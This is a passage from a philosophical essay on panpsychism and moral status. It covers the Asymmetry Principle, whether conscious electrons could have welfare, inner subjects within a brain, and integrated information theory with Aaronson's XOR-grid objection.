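Cohesion comes in degrees, however. Itay Shani proposes that a conscious system is a cohesive one that maintains a characteristic organisation. Roelofs and Buchanan point out that friction and gravity give even a heap of sand some cohesion. Wherever we put the threshold, it could just as well have been slightly higher or lower. This is Chalmers's problem about *n* and *n* + 1 elements again, except that the arbitrary point is now where parts begin to form a further subject.

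How serious a problem a threshold for combination is for a panpsychist depends on why she became one. If she couldn't accept an arbitrary point at which consciousness begins, she should probably be a universalist and accept that thermostats are conscious. If the argument about intrinsic natures persuaded her, she can more easily tolerate a threshold, because that argument concerns what particles are and leaves open when they combine.

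### Whether we can trust the intuition that rocks feel nothing

Most people would reject universalism, and conscious electrons too, because it seems obvious that such things feel nothing. Roelofs and Buchanan, who want to defend panpsychism, find that this intuition is part of a ranking of things by how likely they seem to be conscious. Awake adult humans come first, followed by mammals, birds, babies and dreaming people. Fish and flies are in the middle, where most of us are unsure. Trees, jellyfish and bacteria come lower, and rocks, raindrops and radiators are at the bottom. People disagree about where in the ranking consciousness stops, but rarely about the order. Hardly anyone, for example, thinks that plants are conscious and fish aren't.

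Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, has suggested that we shouldn't rely much on such intuitions, since people once found it obvious that the earth stands still. Roelofs and Buchanan think this goes too far, because we use the same ability to judge that a rock feels nothing and that a crying friend who has fallen over is in pain. If that ability were worthless, we would have little reason to think that anyone else is conscious.

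They conclude that we should trust the intuition that something is conscious, but not the intuition that something isn't. They call this the Asymmetry Principle, and it rests on two premises. First, we can intuitively detect only the kinds of experience that we know from our own case, such as pain, desire or attention. Second, we detect consciousness only by recognising particular experiences in a thing and inferring from them that it is conscious. If something had only experiences utterly unlike ours, we would detect none of them, so it would seem to us to have no experiences at all, just as a rock does.

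Both premises are plausible, and if they are true, the intuition about rocks is weak evidence against panpsychism. Similarly, a metal detector's silence over a field is a reason to think there is no iron there, but not that there is no wood. However, the weakness of the intuition isn't evidence for panpsychism either. The Asymmetry Principle would protect any theory of hidden experience equally well, including one on which only granite is conscious, so panpsychists still have to rely on their positive arguments.

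The principle also concerns only intuitions, and a sentientist may have other evidence. General anaesthesia removes a patient's consciousness but leaves her particles in place, which suggests that consciousness depends on what a brain is doing. A panpsychist can reply that only the patient's own experience stops, while her particles go on having theirs. This reply is consistent, but it means that anaesthesia could never count against panpsychism, and people who expect a theory to be falsifiable will see that as a weakness.

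The principle also doesn't protect every conscious thing to the same degree. Roelofs and Buchanan call experiences "alien" if they are unfamiliar in every respect except that they are conscious. A bat's sonar experiences aren't alien in this sense, because we can recognise them as a kind of perception, but an electron's might well be. Chalmers's thermostat is a less clear case. He reached it through a series of simpler and simpler perceivers that began with humans and mice, and he ascribed experience to it because it tells hot from cold and acts on the difference. If its experiences are a very simple form of perception, they are partly familiar, and our strong impression that it has none is evidence against them. If they are completely alien, that impression is little evidence against them, but it is harder to see why Chalmers's series should lead us to expect them.

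## Whether panpsychism spreads moral status everywhere

*Panpsychism and Moral Status* argues that moral status requires a capacity for pleasure and pain, whereas panpsychism implies only consciousness of some kind. The post therefore rejects an inference people sometimes make from panpsychism and sentientism, that oysters and fruit flies must have moral status. Similarly, a sentientist who believes that every electron is conscious still has to decide whether electrons matter morally.

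Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, break the problem into three questions: whether electrons have moral status, how much each one matters if so, and whether that would give us reasons to act differently. They choose electrons because the most popular form of panpsychism makes fundamental particles conscious, and they leave aside the view that mountains are conscious. They conclude that conscious electrons would plausibly have moral status and that it isn't easy to show that each one matters only trivially, but they think we may still have no reason to change anything we do.

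### Two routes to moral status for an electron

Gottlieb and Fischer assume that every welfare subject has moral status, so they ask what could make an electron a welfare subject. Perhaps the capacity for any kind of consciousness is enough, in which case a conscious electron qualifies.

They test this idea on an imaginary subject called Grey, whose only experience is of a uniform, unchanging grey visual field. If that experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, they say, whether Grey's life can go better or worse depends on the correct theory of welfare. Some philosophers think that knowledge is good for people whether or not it brings them pleasure. Some also think that merely having an experience is a way of knowing something. If both views are right, Grey and an electron each have a little knowledge, which is good for them.

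This answer depends on two controversial assumptions, and people who count knowledge as part of a good life usually mean something richer than acquaintance with grey. Grey's welfare would also never vary, since his experience never does. An affective sentientist will deny that he has moral status.

To satisfy her, an electron would need experiences with valence. Gottlieb and Fischer admit that we can hardly imagine what it is like to be an electron, which, unlike a bat, doesn't even perceive things. But they think the usual motives for panpsychism give us a clue. Many panpsychists want human experience to follow from the experiences of particles and the way the particles fit together. Gottlieb and Fischer take two constraints from the philosopher Pat Lewtas. A particle's experience should be no more complex than is needed to explain ours, but the explanation should leave no gaps.

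Suppose Jane falls down the stairs and breaks a bone. Her pain must follow from what her particles experience, together with their arrangement. Gottlieb and Fischer don't see how it could follow unless the particles' experiences already have some kind of valence. They add that Itay Shani takes feelings, rather than sensations of colour, to be the most basic experiences. On that view, valence would be the first thing to expect in a very simple subject.

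Roelofs and Kuske call this the genetic argument, and they question its main premise, that valence can't arise from anything without valence. Valence might arise when experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant blend or combine in a particular way. Those experiences could still somewhat resemble valence. Roelofs and Kuske mention Freud's late idea that the mind must first "bind" raw excitations before the drive towards pleasure can govern them.

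Freud's idea doesn't explain how binding would make an excitation pleasant, so this is only a sketch. But panpsychists probably need some sort of blending anyway. Physicists recognise fewer than twenty kinds of fundamental particle, while people experience a vast range of colours, smells and moods. Unless each kind of particle has a huge stock of experiences, some of our experiences must have qualities that their ingredients lack. If the smell of garlic can come from experiences that smell of nothing, perhaps pain can come from experiences that don't hurt. A defender of the genetic argument could reply that blending has limits. Mixing colours never produces a sound, and mixing neutral experiences might likewise never produce one that feels bad. Nobody has shown which comparison is right, so a panpsychist should take valence in electrons seriously as a possibility, but not treat it as a consequence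 of her view.

### What an electron's behaviour can tell us

We usually judge whether an animal is in pain by how it acts. Panpsychists can do the same, since many of them think that the kind of experience a thing has corresponds to how it functions. Brian Tomasik, whom Roelofs and Kuske quote, finds a very crude form of nociception in electrons. Nociception normally means a nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, but Tomasik uses the word to mean noticing and avoiding a stimulus. An electron receives information about another electron through the particles that carry the force between them, and it moves away.

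Roelofs and Kuske think this stretches the word too far. Avoidance isn't even a reliable sign of suffering in people. As *Panpsychism and Moral Status* points out, a spinal reflex can make someone pull away while she reports feeling no pain, and a few people report pains they don't find unpleasant.

Even if the electron's movement expresses a feeling, we can't tell which one. Perhaps being close to another electron hurts and moving away brings relief. But perhaps distance is pleasant, or the electron enjoys being pushed. When the forces on a particle balance, it might be content or frustrated. Everything an electron does fits a story about pleasure as well as one about displeasure, which Roelofs and Kuske call the symmetry argument.

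Someone who accepts the genetic argument will conclude that electrons feel good or bad and that we can't find out which. Someone who doesn't accept it may take the lack of any distinctive pattern as evidence that electrons feel neither, and an affective sentientist could then deny them moral status.

The symmetry argument supports the conclusion about ignorance better. A missing pattern is evidence of missing valence only if valence would have produced the pattern. In animals it plausibly would, because a hungry rat will endure a shock to reach food, and an injured one will guard its wound. An electron makes no such choices. If its feelings are just the inner nature of its charge, as a Russellian panpsychist may think, they would accompany the same simple push whether they were pleasant or horrible.

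### How much an electron would matter

Beings with moral status may not all matter equally. Some philosophers discount the welfare of certain beings, so that the same amount of pain matters less in a pig than in a human. Others give equal amounts of welfare equal weight but think humans usually have more welfare at stake. Gottlieb and Fischer consider whether either approach would make electrons negligible.

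One justification they explore for a discount is that some individuals are replaceable. If a rosemary bush dies, a new bush replaces it perfectly, but another child doesn't make up for the loss of a child. Electrons seem as replaceable as anything could be. But if a child is irreplaceable because she has her own conscious point of view, then so is a conscious electron. If she is irreplaceable because she is self-conscious, then young infants are probably replaceable, which is hard to accept. Many theorists also hold that every experience includes some minimal awareness of oneself, and if they are right, even electrons may be self-conscious. Relationships could instead make a child irreplaceable, since parents wouldn't accept a different baby in exchange for theirs, but then how much a baby matters would depend on whether anyone loves it.

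The other approach compares capacities for welfare. Gottlieb and Fischer define an individual's capacity for welfare as the total welfare it can have over its life. This depends on its lifespan and its welfare range, the difference between the best and worst its welfare can be at one time. An electron's welfare range is presumably tiny. But electrons last as long as the universe, and Lewtas argues that they have their experiences continuously, just as they always have their mass.

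The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or more than 170 million human lifetimes of 80 years. So even if an electron's welfare range were only a hundred-millionth of a person's, an electron as old as the universe could have had more welfare, or more suffering, than any person ever has. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that electrons may have a greater capacity for welfare than any other kind of welfare subject.

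A lifetime total matters little to most decisions, however. If we can spare somebody ten minutes of pain, it hardly matters whether she will live another year or another fifty. For the same reason, ten bad minutes for one electron would be trivial if its range is so small. Its long future matters only when we can affect all of it, for instance by destroying the electron.

The number of electrons is a bigger worry. A human body contains more than 10<sup>28</sup> of them. If each had a hundred-millionth of a person's welfare range, their combined welfare range would be about 10<sup>20</sup> times that of the person they belong to.

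### Why we may have no reason to act differently

Everything we do moves electrons, but that doesn't necessarily make them better or worse off. If an electron's experiences are as constant as its mass, we can't change them without destroying the electron.

We can destroy electrons by colliding them with positrons, their antiparticles, as happens in particle accelerators. The two particles annihilate each other and produce photons. On a common view, death harms someone when it deprives her of a good future and benefits her when it spares her a bad one. Annihilation would then harm or benefit an electron depending on whether its future would have been pleasant or miserable.

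Gottlieb and Fischer consider three problems with treating this as a reason for or against annihilating electrons. Epicureans hold that death is neither good nor bad for the one who dies. Physics might also turn out to have different fundamental entities, whose welfare we couldn't affect. The most serious problem is that we don't know whether electrons have good or bad lives, so we don't know whether ending their lives does them a favour.

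They mean that we have no idea what causes an electron pain, not that we lack a theory of what is good for electrons. If pain is bad, it is bad for electrons as well as for eagles. A bat's experiences are strange to us too, but we know that cutting off its wings would hurt it. If an eel keeps away from something, we have evolutionary and physiological reasons to think it dislikes being near it. We have no such reasons for an electron, and the symmetry argument shows that its behaviour fits liking as well as disliking.

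If an action is as likely to help electrons as to harm them, and by as much, its expected effect on them is zero, which gives us no reason to do it or avoid it. Gottlieb and Fischer compare electrons to sentient aliens too far away for us ever to affect. We could care about such aliens, but we needn't take them into account when deciding what to do.

This reasoning works only if the two possibilities balance exactly, or if we may ignore a slight imbalance. Suppose someone reads Tomasik and becomes 50.001 per cent confident that crowding electrons together hurts them. Every human body contains 10<sup>28</sup> electrons, so that tiny difference could outweigh every human interest. She could reasonably reply that her confidence isn't precise enough for the difference to mean anything, because she couldn't say why it should be 50.001 and not 49.999. But she is then relying on a view about how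 to decide with imprecise beliefs, as well as on her ignorance.

Gottlieb and Fischer consider a related objection, that if things can go well or badly for electrons, there are so many that we may have to devote huge resources to finding out what is good for them. They reply that this would follow only from some maximising theory of decision, on which a large enough benefit is worth pursuing even if the chance of achieving it is tiny. Such theories are controversial, and nobody knows how to begin studying the welfare of electrons.

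The research would also have to tell us something we could act on. If we learned that repulsion hurts electrons, we still couldn't stop them from repelling each other. So the research would help only if electrons have valence, we can discover what affects it, and we can then use that knowledge on a large scale. This makes success even less likely but not impossible, so someone who always maximises expected value can't dismiss the objection. Other people can ignore such remote chances and still think that the question deserves a few philosophers' time.

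Gottlieb and Fischer therefore see no decisive reason for a panpsychist to give up her view. She disagrees with common sense about which things matter, but her disagreement may not affect what anyone should do. An agency theorist who counts thermostats among the things that matter can't say the same, because we know how to frustrate a thermostat. Her view therefore gives us a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to avoid doing so, for example by keeping windows shut in winter.

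This is an advantage for the sentientist if the problem with over-attribution is that it gives us absurd duties. But if it is absurd merely to count such things as moral patients, electrons are as much a problem for her view as thermostats are for her opponent's.

### Subjects inside a person

Ignorance is a less convincing excuse when the extra subjects resemble us. In *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, Crummett (2022) argues that typical adult humans may well contain "non-agential subjects", which are subjects inside an organism that have morally significant experiences but aren't morally responsible for some or all of the organism's voluntary actions. He also argues that ethicists should pay more attention to this possibility.

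The brain's hemispheres are the most familiar candidates for extra minds within a person. A patient can remain conscious after losing one hemisphere, which suggests to some philosophers that the remaining hemisphere already supported a mind of its own. Evan Williams worries that, in the worst case, America contains 300 million human slaves, one in the right hemisphere of each American. Crummett adds that their lives might be worse than death, in which case it is bad for them that we go on living.

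Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, develops the worry through an imagined letter from his own visual cortex, which signs itself Vincent. Vincent processes whatever Coleman looks at, by day and often by night, and can't choose when to start or stop. He has several billion neurons, compared with the 300 million he attributes to a cat, and wonders why the cat should get its own body and life when he doesn't.

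Vincent is frustrated but says he isn't in much pain. He complains mainly that he exists only to serve somebody else, without autonomy, friends or any chance to act. Coleman thinks this would be bad for a sophisticated conscious being even if it didn't mind, just as slavery is bad for a contented slave. Other inner subjects, such as those in the circuits that produce pain, nausea or sadness, may suffer in the ordinary sense.

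Coleman considers several ways in which a panpsychist might avoid this conclusion, and he rejects them all:

- **Inner subjects can't act, so they don't matter.** Crummett suggests that the right hemisphere may lack agency, especially if the left controls it. Coleman replies that what matters is being suited to agency, and that we wouldn't lose our moral status if God blocked our ability to act.
- **Only particles and whole organisms are conscious.** A panpsychist could say that nothing in between gives rise to a subject. But if complexity produces subjects, it should produce them in brain areas that are more complex than a whole cat's brain. Coleman thinks that a rule to exclude just these areas would be arbitrary.
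- **Two subjects can't share an experience.** Hedda Hassel Mørch argues for this. Coleman replies that Vincent could have his own visual experiences while a copy of their contents enters Coleman's mind.
- **A subject can't have other subjects as physical parts.** Coleman sees no reason for such a rule, and it would mean that the particles in our bodies aren't conscious, contrary to panpsychism.
- **Smaller subjects fuse into a larger one and cease to exist.** Coleman finds the appearance of the new subject as mysterious as the appearance of consciousness in a world that had none, which panpsychists wanted to avoid.

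Luke Roelofs instead replies that a pain shared by a person and a part of her brain doesn't give us the same reasons to relieve it as two separate pains in two people would. Coleman answers that if there are two subjects, there must be two experiencings of the pain, and we should take each seriously. He compares the case to that of conjoined twins who share a tumour, where a doctor would have to treat each twin as a patient.

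Coleman argues more convincingly that inner subjects would exist than that their lives would be bad. Vincent can write a letter only because Coleman lets him extend into areas that handle language, and a subject that only processed images might have no idea of freedom and so not miss it. Coleman cites an experiment in which researchers connected ferrets' visual inputs to their auditory cortex, which reorganised itself and let them see. This shows that cortex can learn a new task, but not that an area of cortex could direct a life and is worse off for not doing so.

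If the inner subjects do suffer, our interests will often coincide with theirs. A painkiller that quiets a pain circuit, for example, should help both the person and any subject in the circuit. Vincent's servitude is different, because he can't leave and we can't release him. A duty to free him would make little sense, but Coleman doubts that this settles the matter. He points out that we would be troubled to learn that our breathing killed millions of tiny conscious creatures, even if we couldn't stop. He thinks panpsychists who believe in God face a special difficulty, because they have to explain why God allows this extra suffering.

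Physicalists face this problem too. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* argues that if physicalism is true, it is hard to deny that near each of us are many conscious subjects with nearly the same experiences as ours. Even the best ways of denying this leave many things that differ only trivially from conscious subjects and matter about as much.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species, examined whether brains contain conscious subsystems whose experiences the whole person can't access. It concluded that brains are highly unlikely to contain many groups of neurons related in the right way for consciousness, even if many groups perform functions as sophisticated as those of whole brains. It advised against acting on the idea for now. Its conclusion depends on which relationships matter for consciousness, so a panpsychist who thinks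 that complexity or cohesion alone is enough to produce a subject has less reason to accept it.

### Morozov's normative problem

Morally unwelcome results may also count against panpsychism itself. Morozov uses reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting theories, facts and considered judgements until they fit together. He thinks panpsychism and sentientism are each plausible by this method. Together, however, they threaten to remove the moral difference between stepping on a squirrel, which would be wrong, and stepping on an acorn, which would not.

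In defence of sentientism, Morozov borrows an example from the illusionist François Kammerer. A man wakes every night, completely paralysed, spends two hours in agony, then falls asleep and forgets it. His suffering never shows in what he does or says, but it would be terrible to cause it. Morozov also compares a robot that functions just like a human but feels nothing with a slime that can feel pain but can't think. He finds it plausible that only the slime has moral status. The judgement about the robot is less secure, since Kagan finds it obvious that his robot child has moral status.

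Morozov examines four ways a panpsychist might avoid spreading moral status everywhere. The panpsychist can restrict moral status to beings with valence or, if she wants to include Vulcans with long-term goals, to beings whose experiences give them reasons to act. Morozov objects that particles might have such experiences. If we weren't sure whether the slime could feel pain, we would have reason to treat it carefully, and he thinks the same applies to particles. But we can be careful with the slime because we can guess what would hurt it, whereas nobody knows how to be careful with an electron. Gottlieb and Fischer's point about unknown effects therefore seems to answer this objection.

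He also argues that a panpsychist can't easily confine valence to creatures with complex nervous systems. If she explains valence in physical terms, she loses her advantage over physicalists, who hope to explain all experience that way. If she says it simply emerges in brains, she accepts the kind of emergence she became a panpsychist to avoid. But if valence consists of other experiences in the right combination, as Roelofs and Kuske suggest, she can explain it without explaining consciousness in physical terms.

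Another way to avoid spreading moral status everywhere is to adopt panqualityism, on which particles have no experiences and therefore no moral status. Morozov replies that panqualityists still have to explain how subjects come to exist in a world that had none, which he thinks is the problem of emergence again.

A panpsychist can also separate how an experience feels from why it matters. Kammerer suggests that pain matters because the subject evaluates it negatively, and that we can describe this evaluation without mentioning how pain feels. Simple things, which can't evaluate their experiences, would then have no moral status. Morozov objects that it would be wrong to torture the slime for fun, even though it can't evaluate anything. Either way, the proposal can't help a sentientist, because it amounts to giving up sentientism.

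Finally, a panpsychist can accept that everything has moral status. Morozov calls this the Manichaean strategy, after the ancient religion whose followers believed that all of nature has a soul and that walking on the ground or farming hurts it. People have often extended moral concern to new groups, and duties to the environment don't sound strange today. But Morozov notes that we care about the environment largely because people and animals live in it. A panpsychist would need some other reason for duties to the rocks on a lifeless planet.

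Morozov concludes that none of these strategies fully solves the problem, but he doesn't think the problem refutes panpsychism. A panpsychist can keep the view and revise sentientism instead if they doubt that a moral judgement about acorns is evidence about what is conscious.

### Combinations and their consequences

Keith Frankish thinks panpsychists should deny that consciousness is ethically significant in itself, because no property that is present everywhere can be. Roelofs and Kuske doubt that many will agree, since panpsychists treat consciousness as a deep and important property when they argue for their view. Roelofs and Kuske distinguish radical results, which overturn our everyday moral thinking, from moderate ones, which change it within familiar limits, and conservative ones, which leave it unchanged.

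The most radical result is that everything has moral status, though it may still be unclear what we owe to inanimate things. If we chip a china vase, its owner sees damage, but apart from human purposes the vase has only changed from one state to another. *What are the ethical implications of panpsychism?* likewise holds that even if all physical objects are conscious, we have no duties to inanimate things, but we do have duties to animals and plants because we know something about what causes them pleasure and pain.

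Affective sentientists get more moderate results if they deny that particles have valence, but they then have to say where valence first appears. Freya Mathews puts the line at living things. A guided missile can home in on heat, but she argues that it has no ends of its own, so reaching its target doesn't matter to it. An organism maintains itself, so things can matter to it. If this view gives plants moral status, it raises Philip Goff's question of what vegans should eat.

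Roelofs and Kuske also argue for drawing the line at brains. Injuries don't hurt if an anaesthetic blocks the brain activity they normally cause. Contraception defeats a biological goal, but the people who use it are often delighted, so what is biologically good for an organism can differ from what feels good to it. A brain also weighs several drives against one another, which gives us a better basis for telling pleasure from displeasure than a plant's turning towards the light does. They expect a typical panpsychist to be confident that insects have moral status and unsure about plants, whereas other people may be confident about mammals and birds and unsure about insects.

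The table combines these views under "Some larger things", which covers every version of panpsychism on which particles are conscious but only some of the things made of them are.

| What is conscious | What gives moral status | Where valence occurs | What gains moral status | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Any consciousness | Makes no difference | Everything | Radical |
| Everything | Valence | Everywhere | Everything | Radical |
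| Particles and some larger things | Any consciousness | Makes no difference | Particles, and any larger things that are conscious | Radical |
| Particles and some larger things | Valence | In particles as well as animals | Particles, and any larger things with valence | Radical |
| Particles and at least all organisms | Valence | In all organisms, but not in particles | Plants and microbes | Moderate |
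| Particles and at least all animals with brains | Valence | Only in animals with brains | Insects, for people who doubted that they had it | Moderate |
| Any of the above | Valence | Only in animals that we already count | Nothing | None |

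## Integrated information theory and the conscious grid

Integrated information theory implies that some very simple things are conscious, without relying on any argument about the inner nature of matter. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who first published the theory in 2004, starts from features that all experiences seem to share and works out what a physical system would need in order to have them. This gives a calculation that applies in principle to anything. For a large grid of logic gates that is doing nothing, the calculation implies that the grid is conscious. The grid is a better example for the tu quoque reply than Chalmers's thermostat, because Tononi accepts that the grid is conscious, whereas Chalmers only explores the possibility that a thermostat is.

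### From experience to Φ

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with the fact that experience exists and add five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. Suppose a woman wakes up and sees a white wall, her bed and her body. Her experience exists for her (intrinsicality). It is this particular experience, of a white wall and not a blue one (information). It is a single experience, not separate experiences of the left and right sides of the room (integration). It includes what is in front of her but not the wall behind her head (exclusion). It has structure, since she sees her body on the bed and the bed in the room (composition).

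Each property then becomes a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. Roughly, the system must affect itself in a specific way, as one whole with definite borders, and its parts must also affect one another. As Albantakis and colleagues say, this step is an inference to a good explanation, so someone could accept everything said about the woman's experience and still reject the requirements.

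To find out whether a system meets them, one first imagines putting it into each of its possible states and records how likely each next state is. One then cuts some of its connections, replaces the missing signals with noise, and sees what difference the cut makes. Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position, and both are on. At the next step both will certainly be on. If a coin toss replaces the signal from the first switch to the second, the chance that both will be on falls to one half. Albantakis and colleagues measure the difference as

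*p* × log₂(*p* / *p*<sub>cut</sub>),

where *p* is the probability of the effect in the intact system and *p*<sub>cut</sub> is its probability after the cut. Here that is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit. If the second switch had ignored the first all along, the cut would have made no difference and the result would have been zero. The pair would then be two separate things, however neatly they sat side by side.

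Larger systems can be cut in many ways. Only the least damaging cut counts, after a correction for the number of connections it breaks, because a system that can be divided with little effect is only weakly integrated. The same calculation is repeated from the present state back to its causes, and the smaller of the two results is the system's integrated information.

Many overlapping systems can pass this test, so exclusion keeps only the one with the highest score. In one example from Albantakis and colleagues, a network of three units scores 0.13, two of the units score 0.17 as a pair, and one of those two scores 0.06 alone. By this rule, the pair is conscious, but the whole network and the single unit are not.

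Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, reports an objection to exclusion from Eric Schwitzgebel: if a tiny organism became part of someone's brain, and the two together scored higher than the brain alone, the person would immediately lose consciousness to the larger system. For a sentientist, the person could then lose her moral status because something new was connected to her, even though all her original neurons still worked.

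The current version of the theory uses one number to decide which systems are conscious and another, Φ, to measure how much consciousness each has. Φ adds up the integrated information of all the parts and overlaps in the system's causal structure, so it depends heavily on the wiring. Six units that copy one another around a ring have a Φ of 7.65. When Albantakis and colleagues connected six units in a lattice, with each unit responding differently to its neighbours, Φ was 6,747.

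Tononi and his colleagues have revised the mathematics three times. Version 2.0 considered a system's causes but not its effects. Version 3.0, from 2014, stated the axioms explicitly for the first time, but its Φ counted only the parts of the structure that the least damaging cut affected. Version 4.0 counts the whole structure and uses a new measure of difference. The central idea has stayed the same, but the calculated amount of consciousness in a given circuit depends on the version.

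Another objection, which John Searle raised in an exchange with Koch and Tononi in the *New York Review of Books*, is that information in an unconscious system exists only relative to a conscious observer, as when we treat a computer's voltages as numbers. But the theory uses "information" in a technical sense, for how a system's present state constrains its own past and future, and this doesn't depend on an observer. Searle could still ask why such constraints should involve any experience.

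### How little is enough

Tononi introduces the idea by comparing a person with a photodiode, a sensor that registers only light or dark, when both face a dark room. The photodiode's state rules out one alternative, that the room is light. The person's state also rules out a film, a sunset and, in Cerullo's example, blue elephants running around the room. Tononi thinks this is why the person is much more conscious. But because the photodiode does rule out one alternative, he concluded in a 2008 passage quoted by Cerullo that it "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness".

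That number comes from an older version of the theory. In version 4.0, a system that only passes signals forward has no integrated information, so a photodiode that just switches on a lamp isn't conscious as a whole. But *Integrated information theory* argues that every bit of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any time, so these systems fill space like tiles. Most have almost no content, and Tononi calls these "ontological dust". The photodiode would either contain some of this dust or be part of a larger conscious system.

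Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, nevertheless deny that everything is conscious, citing a heap of sand and a group of people as examples of things that aren't. But smaller things inside the heap may still have experiences, as with the panpsychist's rock, so denying that the heap is conscious doesn't help a consciousness sentientist much.

### Aaronson's counterexample

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the theory allows very simple devices to be far more conscious than we are, because there is no limit to how large their Φ can be. He says he could accept such devices being slightly conscious.

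He uses a simplified measure of Φ. For each way of dividing a system into two parts, A and B, he feeds random inputs to A while holding B's inputs fixed, and counts how many bits of uncertainty result in B's outputs. He then does the same in the other direction and adds the two numbers. He picks the division with the lowest total per unit in the smaller part, and Φ is the total for that division.

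Suppose 10,000 XOR gates form a square grid, 100 on each side, with each gate connected to its nearest neighbours. An XOR gate outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so changing any single input changes the output. Dividing the grid down the middle cuts 100 links. Random signals on the left make 100 gates on the right unpredictable, and vice versa, which gives 200 bits. Splitting off one corner gate would give only 2 bits, but that part contains just one gate. Halving the grid gives a lower value relative to size, 0.04 bits for each gate in a half, so the theory uses that division.

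In a grid of *n* gates, the cut down the middle crosses √*n* links, so Φ is about √*n*, ignoring the factor of two. In a single line of gates, the middle cut breaks one link, however long the line is. The most efficient design is an expander, a network in which each gate has only a few connections but every group of gates, up to a certain size, feeds into a larger group. Φ can then grow in proportion to *n*. The table ignores constant factors.

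| Gates | Φ of a line | Φ of a square grid | Φ of an expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Aaronson's main example comes from the error-correcting codes that protect CDs and DVDs. Suppose the data are the numbers 2, 3 and 1. The code treats them as the polynomial 2 + 3*x* + *x*² and calculates its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 6, 12 and 20. Any three values are enough to recover the polynomial, so a disc that stores a few extra values can still be read after a scratch. Every value depends on all three numbers. This makes the calculation extremely integrated, because however the system is divided, outputs in one part depend on inputs in the other.

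Aaronson proves that in a slightly modified version of this system, Φ equals half the information the system holds. With about 10<sup>14</sup> variables, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain. But the system only evaluates polynomials, which DVD players also do, and nobody thinks DVD players are conscious.

One objection is that a real player does its arithmetic on a chip in which each gate affects only a few others, so the physical device may have a low Φ even if the mathematical function is highly integrated. Aaronson replies that some codes use very few connections per output and still mix information thoroughly, and that one could build a circuit with the same wiring. Another objection is that a decoder runs in one direction and then stops, whereas the theory requires feedback. But feeding each output back in as the next input adds feedback without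 making the process any more intelligent.

### What a theory of consciousness has to get right

Tononi replied in a 14-page essay, which Aaronson answers in detail in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi doesn't dispute the result. He adds that Aaronson didn't need expanders, since an ordinary square grid of XOR gates is conscious too, and says we shouldn't trust our intuition that it isn't.

Tononi also tries to make the conscious grid less strange. When we stare at a blank wall, we are aware of a great many places, each to the left or right of others and above or below them, even though our experience seems empty. He thinks something in the brain must have a matching structure, and a grid does. In a grid, every connected patch of units contributes to the causal structure, and the patches overlap just as regions of a visual field do. Albantakis and colleagues add that much of the cortex at the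 back of the brain, where they expect to find the basis of our experience, seems to consist of similar lattices. So the grid would experience empty space, without thinking or feeling lonely.

Tononi's third argument is that the theory explains facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects consciousness. Its modules have few connections with one another, so on this theory it should contribute little to consciousness. Experiments also support the theory. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response is varied and widespread in a waking brain, but local and uniform in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. A score based on this response now helps doctors assess brain-injured patients.

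Aaronson finds this combination of arguments inconsistent. Tononi treats it as largely uncontroversial that the cerebellum isn't conscious, and counts it in the theory's favor that the theory implies this. But perhaps the cerebellum has an experience of its own that the rest of the brain can't report. If we can dismiss that possibility because it seems far-fetched, we can dismiss the conscious grid too. Tononi could say that the evidence concerns only *our* consciousness, to which the cerebellum plainly adds little. Aaronson answers that the cerebellum's low Φ supports the theory only if we can infer that a region that contributes little to our consciousness probably has none of its own. If we can rely on appearances there, he says, the grid's enormous Φ is evidence against the theory.

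Aaronson's more general point is that we define words partly by clear examples. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would throw away the thermometer, because boiling water is one of the examples that fix what we mean by "hot". Similarly, Aaronson thinks we know what "consciousness" means partly because we can say that a waking person has it and a wall doesn't. On his view, a good theory might surprise us about hard cases such as fish, foetuses and future machines, but a theory that says a wall is conscious isn't a theory of consciousness.

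Adam McKenty, a commenter on Aaronson's post, objected that we can feel the heat of many objects, but each of us knows consciousness directly from only one. Suppose people could feel heat only in an electric kettle. They would notice that the kettle gets hot when it is plugged in and switched on, and they might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug. That would seem as obvious to them as it seems to us that the grid isn't conscious.

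This is a good reply to the claim that the meaning of "consciousness" rules out conscious walls. If there were something it is like to be a wall, we would have been wrong about walls, but the word would have kept its meaning. Aaronson's objection doesn't depend on the claim about meaning, though. We are much more confident that an idle grid feels nothing than that all experiences have exactly five essential properties, or that those properties lead to Φ. When uncertain steps lead to a conclusion that seems very unlikely, it is reasonable to doubt the steps. According to Roelofs and Buchanan's Asymmetry Principle, our intuitions are poor at detecting unfamiliar experiences. That would reduce our confidence that the grid feels nothing, though probably not to the level of our confidence in the formula.

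Cerullo makes it harder to support the theory with facts about the brain. He invents a rival, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, on which consciousness consists in information travelling round feedback loops, measured by a quantity called Omicron. The cerebellum has few such loops, so this theory, like Tononi's, implies that the cerebellum isn't conscious. Both theories also imply that when surgeons cut the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, the patient has two separate streams of consciousness, since each half keeps its own loops and most of its integration. Cerullo calls his own theory trivial, and concludes that predictions it can match lend little support to Tononi's. His argument shows that one can explain the evidence by appealing to feedback, without accepting that consciousness depends on Φ or that everything else with a high Φ is conscious, but it doesn't show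 that Tononi's theory is false.

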